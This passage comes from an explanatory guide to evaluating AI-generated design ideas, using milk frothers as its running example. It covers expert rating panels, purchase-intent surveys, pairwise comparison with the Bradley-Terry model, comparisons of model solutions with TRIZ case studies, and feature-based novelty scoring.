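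GPT-3's ideas were less novel than the crowd's, while the 2025 models' ideas were more novel than those of human teams. Better models probably explain part of the reversal, but the tasks also changed. GPT-3 had to list 100 solutions in one go, whereas each AI team worked towards a single idea and was told that judges would score it for novelty and usefulness. The panels' results don't show how well the models now on sale would generate ideas for a frother.

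### Where panels go wrong

If a panel has only two judges, and one reads "useful" as "on topic" while the other reads it as "worth buying", their average score measures neither, and nobody can tell which reading is unusual. In a panel of five, one unusual reading is easier to spot and affects the average less.

Judges may also know design in general but not the technology they are judging. A specialist in design theory can recognise a clumsy product, but may not know whether a vibrating plate can froth milk. The organiser can ask people who have built similar devices about function and feasibility, and ask the other judges only about novelty and ease of use.

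A judge who scores novelty from memory can compare each idea only with products they know. Language models learn from far more product descriptions than any judge has seen, so a model may reproduce an obscure product that the whole panel thinks is new. To guard against this, someone outside the panel can search shops and patents for the closest match to each idea and give every judge the results. The searcher should spend the same time on human and model ideas.

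Judges can only guess at feasibility when a description is very short. One of GPT-3's solutions was, in full, "A wall-mounted bird-cage-style powder dispenser with a motorized rotor." It scored 1 out of 2 for feasibility, although nobody can tell from this sentence how the powder leaves the cage or how evenly it would land. Judges need a way to record that they can't tell whether an idea is feasible, because otherwise many will choose the middle of the scale.

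Many teams discuss the ideas before scoring them. One confident speaker can then shift everyone's scores, and the judges' agreement is no longer good evidence because they did not reach it independently. Discussion is useful once everyone has handed in their scores. If judges then change their minds, the organiser should keep both sets of scores. Discussing practice ideas beforehand, as the judges for Hu and colleagues did, is less harmful, though some of the later agreement will come from the rules they settled on in that discussion.

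### A rating sheet for the milk frothers

The sheet below departs from the strict CAT by defining its questions and anchoring its scales. Judges can use any whole number from 1 to 7.

| Question | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: how different is it from the closest match in the search? | Nearly the same product | A known principle used in a new way | A principle that the search did not find in any frother |
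| Function: would it froth a cup of milk quickly? | Almost certainly not | As likely as not | Almost certainly |
| Feasibility: could a manufacturer make it? | Only with technology that does not exist yet | After substantial development | With standard parts and methods |
| Ease of use: could a consumer use it with minimal instruction? | Only after training | After reading a page of instructions | At first sight |
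| Overall: does it deserve an engineer's time, compared with the other ideas here? | Among the weakest | About average | Among the strongest |

Each question also needs a "can't tell" box and a line for noting what information is missing. At the bottom of the form, the judge writes the most likely reason the idea would fail, which helps the team more than a low score does.

The instructions can borrow from those in the poetry study by Kaufman and colleagues, who asked raters to read everything twice:

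- Work alone, and do not discuss the ideas until everyone has handed in their sheets.
- Read all the ideas once and sort them into low, medium and high. Then read them again and fill in the scores.
- Ignore the length of the description, the spelling and the quality of the drawing.
- Use the whole scale for the overall question. For the other questions, give the score that fits, even if most ideas get the same one.

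The last instruction differs from the one in the poetry study, where raters had to spread the poems roughly evenly over the scale. An even spread helps rank ideas, but it would force judges to call some frothers infeasible even if a factory could make them all.

Before the session, two or three people should try the sheet on about ten ideas from outside the pool, so that the organiser can fix any wording they interpret differently. The organiser should leave "can't tell" answers out of the averages and count them separately for human and model ideas. An idea that gets many of these answers needs a fuller description before anyone rejects it.

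## Ratings and rankings by users

An appliance engineer can estimate whether an ultrasonic plate would froth milk, but has no special knowledge of whether people want one. Potential buyers know how often they drink cappuccino, how much counter space they have, whether a noisy machine would wake a flatmate, and whether they would bother to wash a jar with a spring in it.

Most users can't tell whether a factory could make the plate at a price they would pay, or whether a vibrating electrical part is safe in a cup of milk. Some dangers don't show in a description. For example, bacteria can grow in milk trapped behind a seal, but a buyer reading about quick foam is unlikely to think of that.

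A user who says "I would buy this" assumes the product works as described. If a model describes a silent frother that makes foam in five seconds, and a student honestly writes that frothing takes a minute, the model's idea has an unfair advantage. An engineer should therefore correct impossible claims before users see the ideas, checking human and model ideas equally strictly.

### The purchase-intent survey

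The usual way to ask users about a new product is a purchase-intent survey. Terwiesch and colleagues ran theirs in roughly these steps:

1. Recruit people from the market that the product is for. The researchers recruited college-age Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
2. Give each person a random share of the ideas, mixed across sources and in random order. With 400 ideas and 200 respondents, each person saw about 40 ideas and each idea got about 20 answers.
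3. For each idea, ask whether the person would buy it. The five possible answers are a definite no, a probable no, "might or might not", a probable yes and a definite yes.
4. Turn the five answers into the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
5. Average the numbers for each idea, and then compare the sources with a statistical model that allows for generous and strict respondents.

Suppose 20 people consider a steam nozzle for frothing milk. Three answer "definitely would not", five "probably would not", six "might or might not", five "probably would" and one "definitely would". Scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, their answers add up to 9, so the mean is 0.45, or 45%.

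The nozzle's 45% is a weighted average of people's answers, not the share who would buy it. Only one person in the example was sure, and each "might or might not" counted as half a sale. When Terwiesch and colleagues applied more cautious weights to the same answers, the average for the student ideas fell from 40.4% to 7.6%. The two averages for the GPT-4 ideas were still higher, at about 9% and 10%. How well stated intent predicts sales is a separate question.

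The weights can matter more when a team compares two individual ideas. If an ultrasonic frother gets eleven answers of "definitely would not" and nine of "definitely would", its mean is 0.45, the same as the nozzle's. If a "definitely would" instead counts as 0.4, a "probably would" as 0.2 and everything else as zero, the nozzle scores 0.07 and the ultrasonic frother 0.18. A company that can survive on sales to a small group of keen buyers should prefer the ultrasonic frother, but it would miss the difference if it saw only the two means of 0.45. The counts of all five answers are therefore worth keeping.

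### What buyers thought of GPT-4's ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues measured purchase intent in Study 1a. In Study 1c, they asked a new panel how novel each idea was "relative to other products you have seen", on a five-step scale from "not at all novel" to "extremely novel". They again converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and collected about 20 ratings per idea.

| Source | Ideas | Mean purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 for intent | Mean perceived novelty |
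|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

Both pools of GPT-4 ideas scored higher on purchase intent than the students' ideas, by more than chance would explain, and rewriting the student ideas in GPT-4's style narrowed the gap only slightly. The difference between the two GPT-4 pools is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 6.0 percentage points, so the examples in the prompt may not have helped.

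GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas, although it supplied only half of the 400. This share is much more striking than a lead of six to nine points because a modest rise in all of a group's scores can greatly increase the number that pass a high cutoff. GPT-4's lead was about 6 points at the median, 8 at the 90th percentile and 11 at the 5th percentile, which looks more like a general improvement than a particular advantage in producing outstanding ideas.

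Some ideas also reached the top 40 partly by luck, because a mean of 20 ratings is imprecise. A company that plans to build one of these ideas should have new respondents rate all 40 again.

GPT-4's lead in purchase intent came from ideas that people rated as less novel. Terwiesch and colleagues split the ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty. GPT-4 had 74 ideas in the upper half for purchase intent but the lower half for novelty, compared with the students' 30. The students had 69 ideas with the reverse pattern, compared with GPT-4's 34. Each source had 48 ideas in the upper half on both measures, so a company looking for products that are both new and wanted would have done equally well with either, at least by this undemanding standard.

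Consumers, like experts, judge novelty against the products they know. Their ratings are good evidence of whether a product would surprise its buyers, but they don't reliably show whether anyone could patent it.

These results are also dated, because the version of GPT-4 is from March 2023 and today's models are much more capable. The $50 price limit also kept the products simple enough for student teams working for one semester. College students can easily imagine using a laptop stand, but their opinion of a pump for a chemical plant would be much less useful, whichever model designed it.

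### Choosing between pairs

Users may interpret the points on a rating scale differently, so that one person's "probably" is another person's "might or might not". They avoid this problem if they compare ideas with each other instead of rating each one. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the example of weight, where people differ when they estimate how heavy a single object is but agree on which of two objects is heavier.

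With five or fewer ideas, each user can rank them all. A ranking of five frothers shows which one the user prefers in each of the ten possible pairs. Two hundred ideas are too many to rank sensibly, so for larger pools the evaluator shows each user two ideas at a time and asks which one they would rather buy.

Novices can do well at such choices when the question is about appearance. Tanner and Landay had 53 novice and 52 expert designers compare websites for aesthetic appeal. The novices picked the site with the higher established rating 76.5% of the time, and the experts 81.2%. Accuracy depended most on how far apart the two sites' ratings were, but also on how the researchers arranged the comparisons. Participants were correct 83.6% of the time under one arrangement and 74.1% under another, a larger gap than between novices and experts.

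To turn many choices into one score per idea, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each idea a positive number called its strength, written *s*. The probability that users choose idea *i* over idea *j* is then:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose users choose a battery whisk over a steam nozzle in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the steam nozzle over a shaken jar in 12 of 20.

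- A beat B 15 times and lost 5 times, so A is 15/5 = 3 times as strong as B.
- B beat C 12 times and lost 8 times, so B is 12/8 = 1.5 times as strong as C.
- A is therefore 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as strong as C.
- If C has a strength of 1, A has 4.5, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or about 82%.

No user had to compare A with C. The prediction is rough, though, because it is based on only 40 choices, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 95%.

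With more ideas, a computer guesses each idea's strength, then corrects the guesses repeatedly until they stop changing. To correct an idea's strength, it divides the number of times the idea met each opponent by the pair's combined strength, adds up the results, and divides the idea's total wins by that sum. The strengths in the example no longer change. A won 15 times and met B 20 times, and their combined strength is 6, so A's new strength is 15 ÷ (20/6) = 4.5, the same as before. An idea gains more from beating strong opponents than from beating weak ones.

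The method needs comparisons that link all the ideas. If raters compare student frothers only with other student frothers, and model frothers only with other model frothers, the evaluator gets two separate scales and can't tell which source is better. The formula also can't give a finite strength to an idea that wins all its comparisons.

### How many comparisons

A pool of 200 ideas contains 19,900 possible pairs, but users need to see only a small share of them. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per idea, or 2,000 in total, and note that other researchers have suggested five to 17. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined 101 earlier datasets and found that ten per item was generally enough. Users who want different things from a frother will probably need more comparisons than judges who share a standard.

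Comparing ideas in pairs does not reduce the amount users have to read. Each comparison involves two ideas, so in 2,000 comparisons of 200 ideas, users read 4,000 descriptions, or 20 per idea on average. They would read the same number in a survey that collected 20 ratings per idea.

Closely matched pairs are more informative than lopsided ones. In Jones and Davies's formula for the precision of the scores, a pair in which one side has a 53% chance of winning contributes about three times as much as a pair in which one side has a 91% chance. Some software therefore picks closely matched pairs as the results come in. Jones and Davies still advise choosing pairs at random, because the software's selection can make the scores look more reliable than they are.

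### When the choices go round in a circle

Users sometimes prefer the whisk to the nozzle, the nozzle to the jar, and the jar to the whisk. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these choices, whatever strengths it assigns, because it ranks all ideas from weakest to strongest.

A single person who makes such a circle may have been careless, may see the three ideas as nearly equal, or may have used a different standard for each pair, such as price for the first, speed for the second and noise for the third. A circle can also appear when every user is consistent. For example, a third of the users might rank the ideas, from best to worst, whisk, nozzle, jar; another third nozzle, jar, whisk; and the rest jar, whisk, nozzle. Two thirds of the users then prefer the whisk to the nozzle, two thirds the nozzle to the jar, and two thirds the jar to the whisk. The model would give all three ideas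 the same strength, and the evaluator might conclude that users don't care which one they get, although every user has a clear favorite.

An evaluator can catch this by comparing the model's predictions with users' actual choices. In the worked example, 20 users could choose directly between A and C. If C won 14 times, although the model gives it an 18% chance each time, a single score per idea would poorly describe what users want.

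Researchers can also check individual judges. Jones and Davies describe a statistic that grows when a person often makes choices that are unlikely under the model, and suggest recalculating the scores without that person to see whether anything changes. A teacher who marks essays differently from the others may well be careless, but a buyer who chooses differently may have different needs, such as a café owner among students. It is therefore better to look for a separate group of customers before deleting anyone's answers.

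### Why the winner may still be a bad idea

Strengths are relative, like the scores of an expert panel that compares ideas only within the pool. Multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the best of 200 useless frothers may score as high as the best of an excellent pool.

One remedy is to include a product that already sells, such as an ordinary battery whisk, without telling users which one it is. If users usually choose it over the best new idea, the team has little reason to continue. Another is to let users answer "I would buy neither". The team can also screen the pool with purchase-intent ratings and then have users compare the best ten or twenty ideas in pairs.

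### When crowds misjudge engineering

Researchers can check a crowd's engineering judgement only where they already know the right answer. In *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2015) got that answer by computing how much each of eight designs for a load-bearing bracket would deform under the same load. All eight used the same amount of material. Then 181 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at all eight designs and rated the strength of each from 1 to 5.

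The crowd's average was off by about one point on the five-point scale. The researchers also tried a statistical model meant to identify experts in the crowd and give their ratings more weight. It assumes that experts' answers stay close to the truth, while people who know little guess and so give scattered answers. The model did worse than the plain average, with a typical error of about 1.3 points.

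The assumption that people who agree are right turned out to be wrong. When Burnap and colleagues grouped people who had given similar ratings, they found five clusters. One was fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 0.7 points. People in each of the other four also agreed with one another but were wrong, by about 2.5 points in the worst case. The model could not distinguish shared knowledge from a shared mistake. Removing the four wrong clusters did not help either, because their errors had partly cancelled out those of other people. A team that surveys users about the strength of a part therefore can't correct the result afterwards by looking for agreement.

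Some engineering training makes raters much more accurate. Gecer Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems*, had 15 graduate students in mechanical engineering rate the same brackets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error of their average rating was 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the online crowd. When they estimated how much support material a 3D printer would need to print an object in different positions, their error was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for 100 online workers.

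Gecer Ulu and colleagues then had 15 students with a background in engineering design or product development rate 114 early concepts, including devices for shelling peanuts without electricity. This time there was no right answer, so they compared the students' ratings with those of two trained experts. The students' average differed from the experts' by 0.24. The researchers consider this a marked decline, but it is not much worse than the 0.20 for the brackets, and some of the difference may come from the experts, whose agreement on quality was only fair. The researchers leave open whether the students or the experts were at fault.

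Psychology students judged effectiveness much better in the mousetrap study by Kaufman and colleagues, probably because people are more familiar with mousetraps than with how brackets bend.

### Users as stand-ins for experts

Companies often want users to do the first round of screening because experts cost too much. Magnusson, Wästlund and Netz (2016), in *Exploring Users' Appropriateness as a Proxy for Experts*, tested such screening on ideas for wireless products and services, using one panel of users with technical skills and one without. Neither panel's absolute scores matched those of professional experts, but both panels ranked the ideas much as the experts did and could pick out the same top ideas.

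A company that uses such a panel should therefore keep a fixed share of the ideas, such as the best fifth, rather than every idea that scores above a set threshold, such as 5 out of 7. Magnusson and colleagues also recommend that users rate each idea on relevant criteria, which gives the company more information than a vote for or against.

*Idea Screening in Engineering Design Using Employee-Driven Wisdom of the Crowds* (Onarheim and Christensen, 2011) found a weaker match at Coloplast, a maker of disposable medical equipment. Thirty-five employees from many departments voted yes or no on 99 product ideas from company workshops. Separately, seven senior marketers spent a day choosing 12 of the ideas for development. The employees' 12 favourites included five of the marketers' choices, whereas a random selection would have included one or two. But only 14% of the employees voted yes on one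 of the ideas that the marketers chose. If the employees had screened the ideas first, the marketers would probably never have seen it. That would not necessarily have been a loss, since the marketers may have been wrong about the idea.

The employees also favoured their own work, voting for 81% of the ideas they had worked on and 40% of the others. This made no difference to the overall result, because each person had worked on only a few ideas and the biases cancelled out. The biases would not cancel out if, say, 20 users had helped to design one frother and then voted on it. Less experienced employees tended to prefer ideas with more drawings, even though a professional designer had redrawn everything in one style.

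Members of the public may judge ideas by different criteria from experts. Sukhov, in *Crowdsourcing of idea evaluations to citizens*, found that people mostly preferred ideas about issues they considered important, while feasibility and originality mattered less. People also rated ideas differently depending on how well they understood them. This puts a novel frother at a disadvantage, because most people already know what a whisk does. Before the survey, the evaluator can ask a few users to explain each idea in their own words, then rewrite any description the users misunderstood.

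## Comparing a model's solutions with those of human analysts

An evaluator can give a model a problem that people have already worked through by a documented method, then compare the model's steps with theirs. If the model misses a solution that the people found, the comparison may show where it went wrong, which a panel's rating of its ideas can't show.

The comparison depends on analysts having written down their intermediate steps. TRIZ suits it well because the method has fixed steps, and some textbooks and papers contain fully worked cases.

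Suppose a battery whisk makes foam faster when it spins faster, but also throws milk out of the cup. A TRIZ analyst restates this as an engineering contradiction, in which improving one property of a system worsens another. The analyst picks the two properties from a standard list of 39 parameters, here perhaps "speed" and "loss of substance", and looks up the pair in a table called the contradiction matrix. For most pairs, the matrix lists a few of TRIZ's 40 general principles. If one of them is segmentation, or dividing an object into smaller parts, the analyst might replace the whisk head with several smaller ones.

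TRIZ analysts also look for physical contradictions, in which one property must have two opposite values. The whisk has to spin fast to make foam and slowly to keep the milk in the cup.

### A gantry crane

In *TRIZ Agents*, Szczepanik and Chudziak (2025) compared a team of AI agents with researchers who had used TRIZ to improve a gantry crane, which lifts heavy loads in ports and steel plants. Operators had been lifting heavier loads more quickly, so the cranes overheated and the loads swung dangerously. The human researchers published their case study in 2024 and explained every step.

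The AI team consisted of eight GPT-4o agents with different instructions. One acted as project manager and decided which agent would contribute next. The other roles included mechanical engineer, electrical engineer, safety engineer and TRIZ specialist. Szczepanik and Chudziak gave the agents the problem description from the case study, then chose two runs, combined their results and compared them with the human work.

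| Step | Human case study | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | Components such as the trolley, hoist and hook, and surroundings such as dust and workers | Most of the components, but fewer of the surroundings |
| Effects of the parts on one another | Useful and harmful connections | Missed six useful connections and the harmful one between worker and system |
| Root causes | Overloading and moving too fast | Both of these, plus five others |
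| Engineering contradictions | Parameters included "object-generated harmful factors" and "weight of stationary object" | Stability and load capacity in place of these |
| Physical contradictions | Move fast but also slowly; lift heavy loads but also lighter ones | The same two |
| Solutions | Included a control method that limits swinging, a circuit breaker with sensors, and smart ventilation | The same control method and general improvements to cooling, but no circuit breaker |

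The project manager never called on the electrical engineer in the last step, which probably explains the missing circuit breaker. A panel that saw only the final list of solutions could not have found this fault, and it should be easy to fix.

The matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the problem description already mentions operators who lift heavier loads at a faster pace and a crane that should move fast without swinging its load. A careful reader could take both root causes and both physical contradictions almost directly from it. Szczepanik and Chudziak also based the agents' roles and the order of their work on the case study, so the agents started with part of the human analysis.

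The agents may also have looked up the solution. Szczepanik and Chudziak point out that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before the case study appeared. But the agents could search the web, and in one published exchange an agent searches for gantry crane control systems and receives a journal article. To test whether a model can invent a solution, the evaluator needs to switch off web search or block the pages that contain the answer.

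When two runs are combined, the second can add matches but can't remove any, so the combined result may look better than a typical run.

### Tests on textbook cases and published designs

In *AutoTRIZ*, Jiang and Luo (2024) measured how much a model's answers vary from run to run. In their tool, GPT-4 identifies the contradiction, ordinary software looks up the principles in the TRIZ matrix, and GPT-4 writes the solutions. They ran the contradiction step 100 times on each of ten worked cases from seven textbooks.

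To measure consistency, Jiang and Luo used entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that gave contradiction *i*. H is 0 if all 100 runs give the same contradiction, 1 if they split evenly between two, and 6.64 if every run gives a different one. In four of the ten cases, one contradiction was clearly more frequent than the rest. In the other six, the answers were more scattered, although usually one parameter stayed the same while the other changed.

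In seven of the ten cases, at least one of the tool's three most frequent answers shared one or both parameters with the textbook's contradiction. Three pairs picked at random from the 39 parameters would match this way about 27% of the time, so the tool did much better than chance. But someone who always guessed the most common parameters would also beat chance.

One of the ten cases shows how much a half match can matter. A factory blows metal shot through plastic pipes made for plastic pellets, and the shot wears out the bends. The textbook author chose "speed" and "stability of the object's composition" as the conflicting parameters. Using one of the four principles the matrix gives for this pair, the author proposed putting a magnet on the bend. The magnet holds a layer of shot against the plastic that absorbs the impacts.

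AutoTRIZ also chose stability, but paired it with "area of stationary object". The matrix gives two principles for that pair, and neither is among the textbook's four. The tool used them to propose a protective coating and a change that keeps the shot away from the pipe wall. Because one parameter was different, all the principles and solutions were different too.

An automatic look-up can return quite different principles for parameters that seem similar to a reader. This casts doubt on one judgement in the crane study. Szczepanik and Chudziak considered the agents' parameters close enough to the human ones, and saw no point in comparing the resulting principles because the look-up is automatic.

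*TRIZ-GPT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) used 34 classic TRIZ cases to compare prompts for GPT-4. It then compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on ten cases that appeared after April 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended. For each case, it calculated recall, the share of the published contradictions that the model also listed, and precision, the share of the model's contradictions that were among the published ones.

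The two sets also give a rough check on whether GPT-4 did better on cases that may have been in its training data. With the prompt that worked best on the classic cases, its recall was 0.69 for those cases and 0.54 for the recent ones. The drop could mean that the model had memorized some of the classic cases, but ten cases are very few, and the recent ones may have been harder. Precision was slightly above 0.3 for both sets, so about two thirds of the contradictions that GPT-4 listed were not in the published analyses.

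Listing more contradictions is also an easy way to raise recall. When Chen and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, recall on the classic cases fell to about 0.25. They suspect that GPT-4 listed few contradictions because the examples did. An evaluator who compares two models by recall should therefore limit both to the same number of contradictions.

For the solution step, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the principles that the original designers had used, which usefully prevented a different choice of parameters earlier on from affecting the result. On the classic cases, the embeddings of GPT-4's solutions and the published ones had an average cosine similarity of about 0.82. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between GPT-4's solutions and published solutions to unrelated problems. If unrelated solutions scored 0.78, for example, 0.82 would be unimpressive.

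Chen and colleagues looked more closely at one recent design, a robot that travels inside pipes of different diameters. The designers had used the principles of segmentation and "beforehand cushioning", and their solution included flexible and spring-loaded parts. GPT-4 proposed similar features when given the same two principles, but GPT-3.5 did not. The similarity is partly due to the principles themselves, since anyone who has to add cushioning to a robot is likely to think of springs.

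All these scores come from old models, but the problems with using overlap as a measure remain.

### Why overlap is a poor measure of quality

A comparison with a single reference counts every good solution outside the reference as a miss. Szczepanik and Chudziak describe the ideal result as one in which the agents reproduce the case study's exact solutions and intermediate steps, so a team of agents that invented a better crane would fail by that standard.

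In a longer version of *AutoTRIZ* (2024), a less familiar answer proved more useful. The researchers ran the tool 100 times on cooling electric vehicle batteries with heat pipes, which are sealed tubes that carry heat away as a fluid inside them evaporates and condenses. A report based on the most frequent contradiction proposed curved pipes and rotating elements, similar to existing designs. A report based on the second most frequent contradiction suggested nesting the pipes in channels shaped to fit the batteries, which led the researchers to design a flat heat pipe with connected chambers.

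The researchers calculated that a battery module with the flat pipe would store 206 watt-hours per litre, compared with 166 for the better of two existing designs. An evaluator who scored the reports by their overlap with existing designs would have preferred the first report. However, the researchers did much of the design work themselves, so the improvement is only partly due to the model.

A model's solution may also match the analyst's because the model saw the case in training. The textbooks that Jiang and Luo used date from 1999 to 2013, so some of the cases may well have been in GPT-4's training data. In their metal-shot run, the tool didn't propose the textbook's magnet, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating the book. If it had, nobody could have told whether it had worked out the answer or recalled it.

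The reference analysis may also differ from what most experts would produce. Jiang and Luo note that a textbook analysis usually comes from one expert or a small group, and say it can't serve as a "golden standard". Another expert might have started the metal-shot problem from wear rather than speed. Textbook authors also need examples that teach the method clearly, and companies seldom publish details of how they used TRIZ, whether or not it worked. Published cases are therefore likely to be tidier than the problems engineers usually face.

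### Scoring success separately from rediscovery

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this difficulty by scoring each solution twice. A solution counts as a success if it is feasible and solves the problem, and as a rediscovery if it also matches the published solution.

Their problems came from 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A model turned each paper's abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. A second model, given only this statement, proposed a solution and revised it after criticism, and another model judged the result. The best solver succeeded on 70% to 74% of the problems, depending on which model criticised its drafts, but its rediscovery rate was 17% to 19%. So on more than half of the problems, the judge accepted a solution that would have failed a comparison with the paper's.

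Comparing a model's solutions with the published ones can still show what kinds of ideas the model lacks. One paper looked at how to speed up AI agents that carry out tasks in sequence. Its solution came from processor design, where a chip starts on the likely next step before it knows whether that step is needed. The models instead proposed storing earlier results and compiling the code. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models handled familiar methods well but had trouble borrowing ideas from other fields.

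The success rate depends on which model judges the solutions. When Mishra and colleagues switched judging models, the best solver's success rate rose from 74% to 84%, while its rediscovery rate barely changed.

Twenty machine-learning researchers also compared model solutions with published ones, without knowing which was which. The problems came from papers submitted to the 2026 conference, after the models' training had ended. In 73.5% of the comparisons where the researchers had a preference, they thought the model's solution was more likely to solve the problem. They agreed only weakly with one another, with a kappa of 0.16 on that question and 0.24 overall. They also saw a solution extracted from each paper rather than the paper itself, so the published solutions may have lost details that would have made them more convincing.

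Nobody implemented the models' proposals, and machine learning research problems differ from engineering problems. An engineering version of the comparison would need judges who can tell whether a magnet or a coating would last longer on a pipe bend.

### A sounder comparison

A model's overlap with one analyst is hard to interpret without knowing how much two competent analysts would overlap. The evaluator can measure this by having several people solve the same problem:

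1. Choose a problem with no published solution, and write a brief that doesn't hint at the answer.
2. Have several experienced analysts solve it alone, with the same method, time limit and number of solutions.
3. Run the model many times on the same brief, and keep the results of each run separate.
4. Ask two people who don't know the sources to decide independently which solutions are the same, using a written rule. As with analysts who sort ideas into categories, the result depends on how broad the rule is. "Better cooling" and "a fan with a self-cleaning filter" could count as one solution or two.
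5. Calculate the overlap between each pair of analysts, and then between each run of the model and each analyst.
6. Have a panel rate all the different solutions without knowing who proposed them.

The following example uses invented numbers. Four analysts each propose five ways to stop a fast whisk from splashing milk. The evaluator groups the matching proposals and gets a list of 11 different solutions.

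| Analyst | Solutions proposed |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 |
| D | 1, 4, 7, 9, 11 |

Any two analysts have two of their five solutions in common, so the human baseline overlap is 40%. The evaluator then runs the model 20 times, with five solutions per run. On average, a run shares 1.5 solutions with each analyst, an overlap of 30%.

If analyst A's work had been the only reference, the evaluator would have reported that the model missed 70% of the human solutions. A second analyst would have missed 60% of them, so the model is only slightly further from A than another human would be. If the analysts had agreed on 90% of their solutions, the model's 30% overlap with A would be much more worrying. It also matters which solutions the model misses. A model that never finds solution 1, which all four analysts proposed, has probably overlooked something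 obvious. Missing solution 5 is weaker evidence of an oversight, because only A proposed it.

Overlap with the analysts' list doesn't measure whether the model's other solutions are any good. Suppose the model's 100 answers contain 30 different solutions, eight of which are on the analysts' list. The panel rates the other 22 together with the analysts' 11, and decides that half of the 22 would work, compared with nine of the analysts' 11.

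The model has therefore found 11 workable solutions that none of the analysts proposed, and a simple overlap score would have counted them all as failures. But its unmatched solutions are less reliable than the analysts' solutions, and an engineer would have to find and discard the half that don't work. The model also had 100 attempts, while the analysts had 20 between them. To see whether the model or the analysts find more workable solutions in the same number of attempts, the evaluator should compare the four analysts with random groups of four runs.

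Four analysts give only a rough baseline. They form six pairs, but each analyst is in three of them, so one unusual analyst can shift the average across pairs considerably. Ten analysts would be better, though few teams could afford that many.

Few published studies report a baseline for how often two people reach the same solution to a problem. In experiments on TRIZ, researchers sometimes give one problem to dozens of students, but they usually compare the average quality of the solutions with and without some tool. Jiang and Luo call for many more experts to analyse the same problems.

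Newer studies have mostly added more cases. *Inventive Problem Solving with LLMs* (Wang and Uzzi, 2026) describes earlier tests of language models on TRIZ as typically small, and offers a larger benchmark based on technical sources and US patents. Wang and Uzzi found that models could detect a contradiction more easily than name the correct pair of parameters. More cases make such averages more precise, but a patent describes the solution its inventor chose, so it's not possible to tell from the patent whether another competent inventor would have chosen the same one.

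A team that has only one published case can still ask two or three of its engineers to solve the problem before they read the published solution. If the engineers' solutions match it no more often than the model's do, the team has little reason to reject the model for low overlap with that solution.

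## Measuring rarity and breadth by sorting ideas into kinds

Researchers need a rule for deciding which solutions are the same before they can compare a model's solutions with an analyst's. In feature coding, analysts apply such a rule to a whole pool of ideas by recording each idea's features, which a researcher then counts. An idea scores high for novelty if its features are rare in the pool, and a set of ideas scores high for breadth if it contains many different features. The best-known version is the SVS method, named after Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith.

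### Building the tree

SVS sorts ideas at four levels, from the physical principle down to small details. Two milk frothers might be coded like this:

| Level | What the analyst records | Battery whisk | Ultrasonic plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | The effect that puts air into the milk | Stirring | Ultrasonic vibration |
| Working principle | How the device produces the effect | A motor turns a wire coil | A plate under the cup vibrates |
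| Embodiment | The form of the product | A handheld wand | A countertop base |
| Detail | An extra that leaves the product intact if removed | A hook for hanging it up | A timer |

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher lists the main functions of the product, such as getting air into the milk and supplying power, and starts a separate tree for each.
2. Two analysts who don't know where the ideas came from place every idea in the trees, working independently.
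3. The researcher measures how often the analysts agree.
4. The analysts discuss the ideas they placed differently, write down the rule that settles each dispute, and recheck earlier ideas against it.
5. The researcher counts the ideas on each branch.

Coding ideas by hand is slow. Miller and colleagues coded their 932 frothers with a 20-question survey about features, so one pass through the pool required more than 18,000 answers. Their two trained coders reached an agreement of 0.85.

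Analysts need to define the levels before they start, because the definitions determine how the tree branches. In *Design Variety Measurement using Sharma-Mittal Entropy*, Ahmed, Ramachandran and colleagues treated a frother's power source as its physical principle and its motion as its working principle. Under their definitions, a battery whisk and a battery-powered shaker share a branch at the top level, whereas the definitions in the table above would put them on separate branches at that level.

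### Scoring rarity

Shah and colleagues score the novelty of each feature with a simple formula:

S = (T − C) / T

T is the number of ideas in the pool, and C is the number that share the feature. (They also multiply the result by ten, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose students propose 20 frothers, and a model then adds ten more, all ultrasonic:

| Way of frothing | Students' ideas | Score among 20 ideas | Ideas after the model's ten | Score among 30 ideas |
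|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring | 12 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Shaking | 5 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Steam | 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Ultrasound | 1 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.63 |

To score a whole idea, the researcher gives each function a weight and adds up the weighted scores. If the student's ultrasonic frother plugs into the wall, as half of the 20 ideas do, its power source scores 0.50. With weights of 0.7 for frothing and 0.3 for power, the idea scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50, or about 0.82.

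Adding the model's ideas lowered the frothing score of the student's ultrasonic frother from 0.95 to 0.63 and raised the score for stirring from 0.40 to 0.60, although neither the frother nor the whisks had changed.

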